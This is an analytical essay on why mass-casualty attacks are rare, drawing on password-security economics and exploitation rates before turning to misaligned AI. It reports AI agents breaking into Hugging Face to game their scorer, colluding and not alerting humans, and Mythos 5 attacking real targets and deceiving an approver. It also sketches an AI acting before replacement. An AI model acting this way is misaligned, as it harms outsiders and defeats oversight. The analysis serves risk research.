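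Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) are more sceptical. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, they find only limited evidence that the technology makes terrorists significantly more capable. CSIS expects its effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's interviews give good reason to think that armed groups use AI more than outsiders had assumed, but they don't contradict either assessment.

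Boko Haram has killed thousands of people, so it is willing to kill. When it had a cheap adviser, it tried to get better at the war it was already fighting. This fits Forest's argument that mass-casualty weapons rarely serve a group's aims, and it is some evidence that few people want to cause mass death, even among those who kill regularly.

### Why this can't settle the matter yet

Defences could have produced the same pattern. Breaking Defense criticises AI companies for concentrating on preventing help with weapons of mass destruction and doing far less about conventional attacks. If that is right, attackers may have stuck to guns and bombs partly because chatbots were more likely to discuss them.

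Those safeguards are far from complete, as the GAO test of four chatbots showed. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 simple requests to 27 models, and about a third of the answers contained something a terrorist could use. The models' outright refusal rates ranged from under half to nearly 90%. Two freely downloadable models, altered to remove their safety training, complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests, and nobody can recall such models once people have copied them. So anyone determined to get some help could get it. But turning a usable answer into a working weapon takes much more work, and the novices in Boston struggled even with the filters off.

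Difficulty could also explain the pattern. If chatbots make a raid or a bomb easier but cannot yet get a beginner through months of laboratory work, even someone who wanted thousands of deaths would do better with a bomb. That could change as the models improve. The Boston trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help beginners more. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses. The viruses are not dangerous to people, and making them still took a specialised laboratory, but the novices in the trial did not have this kind of help.

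The period is also very short. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there have been about four years without a mass-casualty attack that depended on a chatbot. Applied to four years, the calculation used earlier for the 80 years without a major biological attack rules out only a yearly chance above about 53%. Preparation takes time too. Aum began its weapons programme in 1990 and first killed several people with a nerve agent in 1994. A group that started in 2025 and worked at the same pace would not be ready until 2029.

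## What computer security shows about targets left alone

Researchers have very few events to study, with no major biological attack in eighty years and only four years of chatbots. Computer security poses the same puzzle, but with billions of possible targets and new attacks every day. Most people protect their accounts badly and plenty of criminals would like to rob them, yet most people are not harmed in any given year.

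In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, first presented in 2011, Florêncio and Herley (2013) asked why everyone isn't hacked every day. In a survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, and about 20% had used a pet's name or an important date as a password. But estimates at the time suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

A determined attacker who has picked out one victim may keep trying until something works, which is why security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. But attackers can't do this to everybody. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that when the internet had about two billion users, even two million criminals would have been outnumbered by a thousand to one.

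### Attacks that don't pay

Florêncio and Herley's answer is that criminals who want money have to make a profit on average. Such a criminal tries one method on thousands or millions of people, without knowing which of them are careless or rich. The expected profit is

(1 − *F*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a particular person falls for the attack, *G* is the amount the criminal would take from that person, *F* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud anyway, and *C* is the cost of reaching all *n* people.

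Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank reverses nine thefts in ten and each of the others brings in $2,000. A criminal could send everyone the same e-mail or spend an hour writing a convincing one for each person.

| | Same e-mail to everyone | An hour's work per person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person falls for it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that the bank doesn't reverse the theft | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
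| Expected gain per person | $0.02 | $4 |
| Cost per person | $0.001 | $10 |
| **Expected profit per person** | **$0.019** | **−$6** |

The crude e-mail earns $19,000 for every million people who receive it. The personal approach fools people 200 times as often, but it loses money. It would break even only against targets who yielded $5,000 per successful theft.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and it can discover the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, a criminal who tries a million people can expect to open one account. If that account holds $100 and a hundred criminals have the same idea, each can expect to make $1, which won't cover the cost of researching a million people.

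A person with a bad password escapes attack because too few others have made the same mistake to make an attack worthwhile, and because criminals can't find out who has without paying to try every user. Florêncio and Herley conclude that all users could be careless without much harm, as long as they were careless in different ways.

Criminals could do better if they knew whom to attack, but good targets are hard to recognise when they are rare. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The criminal then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Even after decades of development, a mammogram is positive only about 14 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

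Stolen access is also hard to turn into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in an irreversible form, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley cites an estimate that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

When ordinary computer users with weak defences escape attack, it is mostly because nobody expects to gain enough from attacking them. Their defences would often fail, and criminals certainly want their money, so neither strong defences nor a lack of bad intentions can explain why so many escape. Some destructive means could likewise go unused because they wouldn't get an attacker what they want.

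Defence is still part of the explanation. Florêncio and Herley think that banks catch a large share of fraud, and that this may protect customers better than anything customers do for themselves. Their paper is mainly a model that fits what people observe, and they had no accounts from criminals to check it against. It shows that the cost of attacking can protect badly defended people, but not how much of their protection comes from that cost rather than from the banks.

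### A hundred thousand flaws

Software flaws provide a more recent count of unused opportunities. The organisations that catalogue new flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In June, the main international forecast was still about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

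VulnCheck says attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, and that this share has been stable. In the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited a similar share of flaws found with AI, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

There are at least three possible reasons why attackers leave nearly 99% of flaws alone.

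One explanation for why criminals leave most software flaws unexploited is that they don't want what those flaws would give them. Many flaws are in obscure programs or lead to nothing valuable, and a criminal who already has one reliable way into a system doesn't need another. This is the closest equivalent in computer security to a scarcity of people who want to commit mass-casualty attacks, although these criminals have plenty of motive for other crimes.

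Quick patching could produce the same result, because companies may fix flaws before attackers get to them. Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser in July, and its own staff had found 401 of them, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). But patching can't be the whole explanation. Of the flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025, about 29% came under attack on or before the day of their official publication, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports. For many of these, no patch can have been available in time. (VulnCheck cautions that some had already appeared in public advisories.)

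Attackers may also lack the time. Somebody has to turn each flaw into a method that works reliably, and skilled people can do only so many. If their time were the limit, a large increase in new flaws would not change the number exploited, so the share exploited would fall.

In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, no more than before, even though far more were being published. In July the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no increase either. But by mid-November VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its own list since January, compared with 884 in all of 2025. It had counted nearly 500 by the end of June, so if these figures measure the same thing, the monthly rate more than doubled in the second half of the year. That would mean a shortage of labour was not a fixed limit, or that AI had begun to relieve the shortage.

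When a device's maker has stopped issuing fixes, patching can't explain why attackers leave some of its flaws alone. Clubic describes one such device in which VulnCheck published 14 flaws, two of which attackers are exploiting. A single flaw is enough to take full control of the device, so attackers may have no use for the other 12. One device proves little, but researchers could use cases like this to separate the effect of patching from attackers' lack of interest.

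The 1.4% figure needs careful interpretation. The website Zero Day Clock doesn't divide exploited flaws by published ones, because many more organisations can now assign flaws their official numbers, which raises the published total without making software any less safe. Attackers also sometimes exploit flaws more than four years old, so the two counts don't cover the same flaws. Even a low share can mean a lot of harm, because criminals can use one flaw against thousands of organisations.

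### Claims that no quiet year can refute

Security advice often takes the form "if you don't do this, you will be attacked". Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could prove such a claim wrong. An attack would show that the claim was right, but the absence of one wouldn't show that it was wrong, because the attack may still come. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

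The weaker claim that a precaution improves security is not much easier to disprove. If people who take the precaution fare no better than people who don't, a defender can reply that it is like a lifeboat, which makes no difference unless the ship sinks. Or the attack may be too rare for the difference to show. If it hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would have to follow millions of people for several years to find out whether the precaution works.

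Evidence can therefore justify adding precautions but never removing them. Herley's example is the rule that people should have a separate strong password for every account. Someone who followed it for 100 accounts would have to memorize about as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

The claim that defences keep mass-casualty attacks rare is hard to disprove. If somebody says that airport screening is necessary to prevent massacres, years without a massacre can't count against the claim. Failed screening tests should count against it, but a supporter can say that other layers of security made up for the failures, or that attackers believed in the screening and stayed away. Either reply may be true, but a supporter could give them whatever happened.

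The claim that few people want to carry out such attacks is just as easy to protect from evidence. Its supporters can call each new attacker a rare exception and say that people who tried and gave up never really wanted to attack. Herley similarly criticises security experts who warn of a "sufficiently motivated attacker", because the phrase is so vague that nobody can show when such an attacker has appeared.

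His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. Screening DNA orders can make such a difference only if people with bad intentions place orders. If they did so regularly before 2023, when nearly all suppliers failed the test, some should have received what they ordered. If none of them placed orders, those years provide no evidence about whether screening works. Judging the defence therefore requires evidence about motive.

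The claim that few people want to carry out mass-casualty attacks can be tested when it specifies how many will try in a given period. "Almost nobody wants to" is too vague to test. A testable version is that fewer than one capable person in 100,000 will try each year. Among 300,000 airline pilots, that would mean fewer than three deliberate crashes a year. Twenty in a year would have refuted the claim, but the actual rate is one every three to six years, well within the limit.

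Herley's argument also applies only to claims without a time limit, so it doesn't affect the rule of three, which tests a specific rate over a specific period.

### Access without use

In February 2024 American security agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. Their choice of targets didn't look like ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis or war. The agencies reported no disruption so far, and China denied the accusation.

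If the agencies are right, these intruders, like the airline pilots, have already got past many of the defences, so their restraint must come mostly from what they want and fear. Disrupting a water supply in peacetime would gain China little, invite retaliation and reveal the intruders' access, which might be far more useful in a war. The intruders may also doubt that an attack would work. These reasons could all apply at once, and outsiders can't tell how much each matters.

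Other states have used such access. Hackers working for Russia spent months inside Ukrainian electricity companies before cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours in December 2015, while Russia was supporting a war in eastern Ukraine. Clubic reports that France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for sabotaging the refrigerators of some 700 French supermarkets. Neither was a mass-casualty attack.

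A period without attacks is much less reassuring about states than about pilots. The 300,000 pilots each decide separately, so their yearly rate of attacks is unlikely to change much suddenly. With one decision, a government can order its hackers to use everything they have on the same day. The chance of such an order may be close to zero in peacetime and high in a war, so twenty peaceful years would be almost no guide to the first week of fighting.

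The known cases are also only those that defenders discovered. Some of the intruders lost their access as a result, so defences may have prevented later disruption.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

Most people who break into computers want money or information. The evidence about neglected targets therefore mainly shows how profit limits attacks, and is of very little use for estimating how many people want destruction. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model leaves out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, attackers who target one particular person, and well-resourced groups that pursue the same target for a long time.

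Those exclusions cover nearly everyone who might attempt a mass-casualty attack. A thief has to profit on average across many victims, but someone who wants to kill thousands may be satisfied with one success, even if it costs everything they own, and doesn't have to turn access into money. They can also find targets with less trouble, because a crowded place or a large public service is easier to recognise than a careless customer with a full bank account. The weakest-link view was wrong for the two billion users, but it is about right for this attacker, who can study one target and look for the easiest way in.

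The fact that criminals ignore 99% of flaws therefore does not show that would-be mass killers ignore most of their opportunities. They might, but for reasons unrelated to profit.

Evidence about destructive hackers is much thinner. Lohn (2025) reviews how AI may change cyber conflict and sorts attackers by what they want. Governments have some of the most advanced abilities, and criminals can be fairly skilled. Terrorists, whom Lohn defines by their wish to disrupt or destroy, have historically had little technical ability. This fits the idea that skill and a wish for destruction seldom go together. But it is a broad description, not a count, and some skilled people with destructive aims may work for governments, in which case Lohn's categories would group them with states.

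Lohn also notes that many researchers think the effects of cyberattacks have been small and reversible. If so, anyone whose aim is mass death has had good reason to prefer a bomb, and the absence of deadly cyberattacks may be due more to difficulty than to a lack of motive. Herley leaves open which targets face the greatest risk from attackers who don't want money.

### What cheaper labour changes

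Human work is the main cost of the personal attack in the table. Suppose an AI system could research each person and write an equally convincing message for $1 instead of $10. The expected gain would still be $4, so a loss of $6 would become a profit of $3. The attack would be profitable against anyone from whom a successful theft would bring in more than $500, down from $5,000. Millions of people whom criminals had ignored would become worth robbing, even if they were as careful as before and the criminals were no greedier.

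Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains why attacks that need work on each victim reach only a tiny fraction of users. Few people have enough money to justify the effort, and criminals struggle to recognise those who do. AI could remove these protections by reducing the effort and helping criminals recognise good targets.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no clear jump in phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. A separate industry count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly. The group that compiled it attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If that is right, criminals lacked cheap addresses rather than well-written e-mails,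 and a tool that only writes e-mails wouldn't have helped them much.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in January 2025, mostly about chatbots that answered questions. AI systems can now do much more of the work themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, they took hours to do what would probably have taken a person weeks, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Business Standard. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, though these figures don't show how much of the change is due to AI.

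*Failure got cheap*, a post on lucavauda's personal blog, reports that one buyer still offers up to $7 million for a complete method of breaking into an iPhone. If AI had made the hardest break-ins cheap, competition among sellers should have pushed that price much lower. An advertised maximum is weak evidence of what buyers actually pay, but it suggests that AI has so far lowered the cost of ordinary attacks more than the cost of the hardest ones.

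Defenders can use AI too. In the example, if the bank used it to reverse 98% of thefts instead of 90%, the expected gain per person would fall from $4 to 80 cents, and the attack would lose money again even at the lower cost. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thought in July that the best AI models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. However, people still have to check and install the fixes, whereas attackers don't have to wait for anyone's approval. Help Net Security reports that AI finds flaws faster than people can check and install fixes for them.

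Cheaper labour would also help attackers who only want to do damage more than it would help thieves. Thieves would still have to get the money out, which takes accomplices and gives banks time to intervene. Until now, a serious attack on a public service has usually taken a skilled team, and most such teams work for governments or for profit. If AI could replace the team, someone without a government's caution or a need for profit could attempt the same attack.

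## What a motivated AI would change

Cheap AI labour makes people who already want to do damage more dangerous. A misaligned AI could be dangerous without any such person, if it had a goal of its own that mass death would serve. The argument for worrying about this has four premises:

1. Destructive means exist that an actor of human ability can use.
2. They go unused mainly because the people able to use them don't want to.
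3. A misaligned AI could be as able as those people and have a goal that using such means would serve.
4. Existing defences would not stop it.

If all four are true, an AI no more capable than people could cause a catastrophe without inventing a new kind of weapon or outwitting everyone on Earth.

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). Nick Bostrom had focused on an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world completely. Sotala proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", enough power to threaten human society with a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI might reach it with one or two dangerous skills, such as manipulating people or breaking into computers, even if it were worse than people at most other things. Sotala noted that human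 intelligence is already enough for enormous harm, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

That example depends on position more than ability. A president can start a nuclear war because of the job, and an equally intelligent AI without the job can't. People without such a position have done much less harm. Pilots have killed hundreds and the September 2001 hijackers killed thousands, but Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and a fortune, killed 22 people in its two main attacks. The record therefore supports the first premise for hundreds or thousands of deaths, but for ten million the premise is still a conjecture, at least outside governments.

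Sotala answers that people may give an AI the position. A company might let an AI run its operations to keep up with competitors. An AI that officially only gave advice could be in charge in practice if its advice had never been wrong and nobody dared to ignore it. Such an AI would be an insider, like a pilot already in the cockpit.

The conclusion would follow even without the second premise. If the means exist, an AI has a reason to use them, and nothing would stop it, then it doesn't matter why people hold back. The premise answers the obvious objection that somebody would already have used the means if it were so easy. It also gives less reason to trust the defences, because few able attackers have ever tested them. If defences were the main reason attacks are rare, the argument would need direct evidence that an AI could get past them.

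### What an AI could gain from mass death

An AI runs on computers that people power, cool and repair. If it killed a large part of the population, it could soon run out of electricity and spare parts, much as a guerrilla group would go hungry if it killed the villagers who feed it.

This restraint applies only to disasters large enough to stop the power stations, and an attack that killed ten thousand people would not do that. It would weaken as robots took over the maintenance. It also assumes that the AI cares what happens later. An AI that only wanted to finish a task by Friday would lose nothing if the power failed on Saturday. The risk that a disease would spread to their own supporters holds back many human groups, but it would not hold back an AI in the same way, because a disease could not infect it.

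Wanting control is also different from wanting destruction. People who worry about AI often argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek money and influence, because these help with nearly everything. But someone who wants to control a country usually wants its factories running and its people at work. An AI that wanted money could earn it, and violence would only attract attention. Mass murder is a bad way for an AI to pursue most goals, for the same reasons it is a bad plan for most terrorist groups.

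The usual reply is that an AI could cause mass death without valuing it. The American writer Richard Hanania argued that an AI would have to gain power through normal politics, which is so complicated that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Several readers answered that killing people is easier than controlling them, because an AI that could kill huge numbers, or threaten to, would not have to predict how voters and governments would react to one another. Hanania thought these were the most important comments he received, and gave up much of his argument from complexity.

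Threats don't have to end in deaths. Nuclear-armed states have threatened one another for decades without carrying out those threats. But people may refuse to give in to an AI, or may not believe its threats until it has done some harm.

An AI could also cause deaths as a side effect, for example by taking resources that people needed to survive. If it knew that many of them would die and went ahead anyway, that would count as a motive for mass killing. Deaths it didn't foresee would be accidents, and guarding against accidents is a different problem.

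An AI might also act because it expected to lose its chance. Sotala imagines AI systems that turn on people, although they will probably fail, because they expect to do worse by waiting. As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 5% chance of getting what it wants if it acts now. It would have a 50% chance if it were still in use in two years, but there is a 95% chance that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 2.5% chance overall, so it does better to act now. Trager and Zagorcheva's point about deterrence applies to this AI too. If it expects to be replaced whatever it does, the threat of replacement gives it no reason to hold back.

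These replies show that mass death could be useful to an AI with certain goals in certain circumstances, but not how common that combination would be. For people there is at least a rate to start from, about one airline pilot in a million each year. There is no comparable rate for AI.

### What AI agents were after in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence about motive. In both, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Nobody died, and the harm was to computers and software or was only attempted. But investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, a record they usually lack for a human attacker.

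The larger incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It began with an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, and published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

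An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. For about 60%, the main goal was to understand the automatic scorer that would mark their work. For roughly 30%, it was to find solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. Many of the agents had received a task they could not do as intended, and they aimed to trick the scorer into passing them anyway.

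The agents broke into a company to pass a test. The investigation found that they were willing to harm an outsider for a fairly trivial goal, but it found no wish to hurt anyone. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did.

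One agent, however, called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which was probably taking part in the attack, blocked a plan to e-mail a real researcher because it considered the plan manipulative. Agents that will break into a company's computers may therefore still refuse to do other things. We can't tell from this incident whether they would refuse to kill people, which is the question that matters most for a mass-casualty attack.

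The investigation also had little chance of answering that question. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that OpenAI had limited it to one week of activity and seven questions. None of the seven covered what else the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. The investigators also could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a small part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, so the 60% is a rough figure.

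The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. The person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

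According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete the challenge. Mistakes in the instructions made the challenge look impossible in some runs, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still attacked outsiders. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", an apt name for granting a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

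AISI was not sure at first whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation to find out. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

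The researchers then edited the model's notes to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When the model reasoned invalidly, it never concluded that a target was real. Ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, so the model seems to have been reasoning towards the answer that let it carry on. In a review of its own earlier incidents, Anthropic found a similar bias, along with "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

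The Mythos 5 case is evidence of indifference rather than malice. Someone who thinks the people in front of him are actors in a drill doesn't want to murder anybody, but he is still dangerous to them if no evidence can change his mind. This indifference would be enough for the third premise if it extended to mass deaths. The test doesn't show that it does, because the harm at stake was far smaller, and AISI warns that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions.

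More cases would help, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to investigate which "motives" drove the agents in the most serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

### Defences that don't depend on fear

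An AI may not care about prison, death or disgrace, so the defences that would still work against it are mostly those that block attacks, such as guards, locks and screening.

Deterrence could still work through the people an AI needed. An AI has no body, so it would still need people for most physical tasks. It could hire or trick them, but they would be as afraid of prison and as unwilling to commit murder as anyone else, and any of them might grow suspicious and tell someone. This protection would disappear if software or robots could do all the work.

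An AI that has no fear for itself may still want to avoid failure. One of the OpenAI agents gave up a risky experiment because it thought the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. Others took the risk, usually because they thought they could no longer pass themselves but could still help the other agents. A strong defence can therefore deter an AI, as it can a person, by making failure look likely, but the effect is weak on an agent that believes it has already failed.

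Developers can also read an AI's reasoning, test it in thousands of invented situations and shut down every copy they control, which police can't do with a suspect. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved. These measures would work even on an AI that didn't care about punishment, but only if someone used them in time. They would not work on a model that strangers had already downloaded.

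Important safeguards were missing in both July incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards on its production systems would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring of agents in training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of raising the alarm, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026), which is a call for denial because it doesn't rely on what the AI wants.

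Killing thousands of people doesn't require defeating an army. Some people think a murderous AI would have no chance because governments would respond with force, and no AI could build an army stronger than America's. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that an AI of human ability could conquer the world, but a poor objection to the idea that it could carry out a mass-casualty attack.

### The three invented cases with an AI

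The three societies each had one successful attack a century, one because few people wanted to attack, one because defences were strong, and one because attacks were hard to carry out. The same AI would have a very different chance of success in each. The table gives that chance for a single attempt.

| Who makes the attempt | Scarce motive | Strong defences | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI of average human ability, facing the same defences as people | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
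| The same AI, if monitoring and its lack of a body prevent nine successes in ten | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| The same AI, if no defence works on it | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |
| An abler AI whose method always works, facing the same defences as people | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |

The first row is the same as for a human newcomer who is certain to try. If AI systems are easier to watch and control than people, the second row is more realistic, and even the society with scarce motive is ten times safer. The third row applies if defences against people fail against an AI, perhaps because they rely on detecting bodies, weapons or nervous behaviour.

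The "scarce motive" column covers both a society where hardly anybody wants to kill and one where many people do but are afraid of prison. The AI's chance of success is 10% in both, because neither decency nor fear holds it back. The four-premise argument therefore works equally well whether people are peaceful or are deterred from trying.

The difficulty of carrying out a mass-casualty attack is the best protection against an AI of human ability that could evade every defence, but it would protect least against a more capable AI. People disagree about how quickly that difficulty could fall. In a debate that Hanania quotes, Steven Pinker argued that making scientists think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because experiments and trials would still take time. Hanania concluded that an AI would need something like research institutes to find the best way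 of killing people, which would at least give humanity some time. This is a reason to expect the difficulty to fall more slowly than AI improves, but it could still fall eventually.

### Copies that share a motive

Human motives vary, but copies of one AI model have the same training, so if one has a dangerous goal, the others may too. Amodei's point that able people usually have too much to lose would not offer protection either, since every copy would be equally able.

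Suppose 1,000 copies each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, as in the societies with strong defences or great difficulty. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption about the 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
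| They are independent | 63% |
| The copies all try the same thing, and succeed or fail together | 0.1% |
| Defenders learn, so each failure makes the next attempt 1% less likely to work | about 10% |
| The copies learn, so each failure makes the next attempt 0.1% more likely to work | 82% |

Copies that think alike may well make the same mistakes, which would bring the chance of any success down towards 0.1%. Defenders would also be very unlikely to let 1,000 attempts go by without changing anything. If they learned at the rate in the table, the chance of a success would be only about 10%, even with unlimited attempts. If they recognised the first failure as an attempted attack and shut down every copy, there would be no second attempt.

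But agents can learn from one another too. In the AISI test, one agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used. Nobody had told the OpenAI agents to help each other, but they shared what they had discovered even when it did nothing for their own tasks. Some gave up their own remaining chances so they could gather information for the others.

This kind of cooperation would remove one of the best defences against human plots, which is that somebody talks. A conspiracy of 700 people would have almost no chance of staying secret, but investigators found none that told a human among the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack.

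Copies of a model don't all behave identically, however. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. When Anthropic restarted it from one point in the worst run, it began the attack 83% of the time, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). Three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic chose a point in a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% doesn't describe Mythos 5 in general. But the gap between the models suggests that copies of one model behave much more like each other than like other models.

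Shared motives also make a record without attacks less informative. Copies of an AI model are more like a single government than a population of pilots who each decide separately. Suppose one model in a thousand has a motive for mass killing, and every model runs as a million copies. Then 999 models have no dangerous copies and one has a million. Watching more copies of a safe model doesn't help predict whether the next model will be safe, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of different models observed. Ten models without an attack would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance of attack above about 26% per model.

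Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws a similar distinction, treating misalignment that is pervasive in a model separately from misalignment that depends on the context. It argues that a severe, undiscovered problem of the pervasive kind is very unlikely. But it calls Anthropic's safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a problem exists, compared with "likely" for most threats from known or context-dependent problems.

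Defenders gain one advantage when all copies of a model share a motive. A developer who finds a dangerous goal in one copy has a warning about all of them and can withdraw the model, whereas a psychologist who examines one pilot learns almost nothing about the others. The developer can also look for the goal before release by running the model many times in situations where it would matter. Such testing works only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

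### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and to training meant to give the models good goals, and they called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

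In terms of the four premises, METR thinks the third is not yet true because the models are not capable enough. It says the evidence is too weak to be confident that they have no dangerous goals, and that Anthropic's monitoring seems weaker than the public evidence suggests. It doesn't say that the models have a motive for mass killing. If METR is right, the main protection from these models is the difficulty of carrying out an attack, and the invented cases show how little that difficulty helps once an AI becomes more capable.

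The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and METR kept all of its conclusions. The reviewers were judging what the models could do without anyone noticing, which is different from general intelligence, because a model can be very good at a set task and still be unable to carry out a long project in secret.

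How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly AI improves. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version.

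Some people close to the companies expect the protection to end soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The article describes his timescale as an outlier even among people who fear such disasters, most of whom think a disaster is more likely to be a few years away. It adds that many of the premises behind these fears are hotly contested.

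Ajeya Cotra of METR, also quoted in the article, expects AI that has gone through a cycle of self-improvement to develop new weapons quickly and overpower humanity easily. She is warning about AI far more capable than people, which would not need existing means of destruction. The four-premise argument concerns an earlier stage, when an AI could do what a capable person can but could not yet win a war against everyone else.
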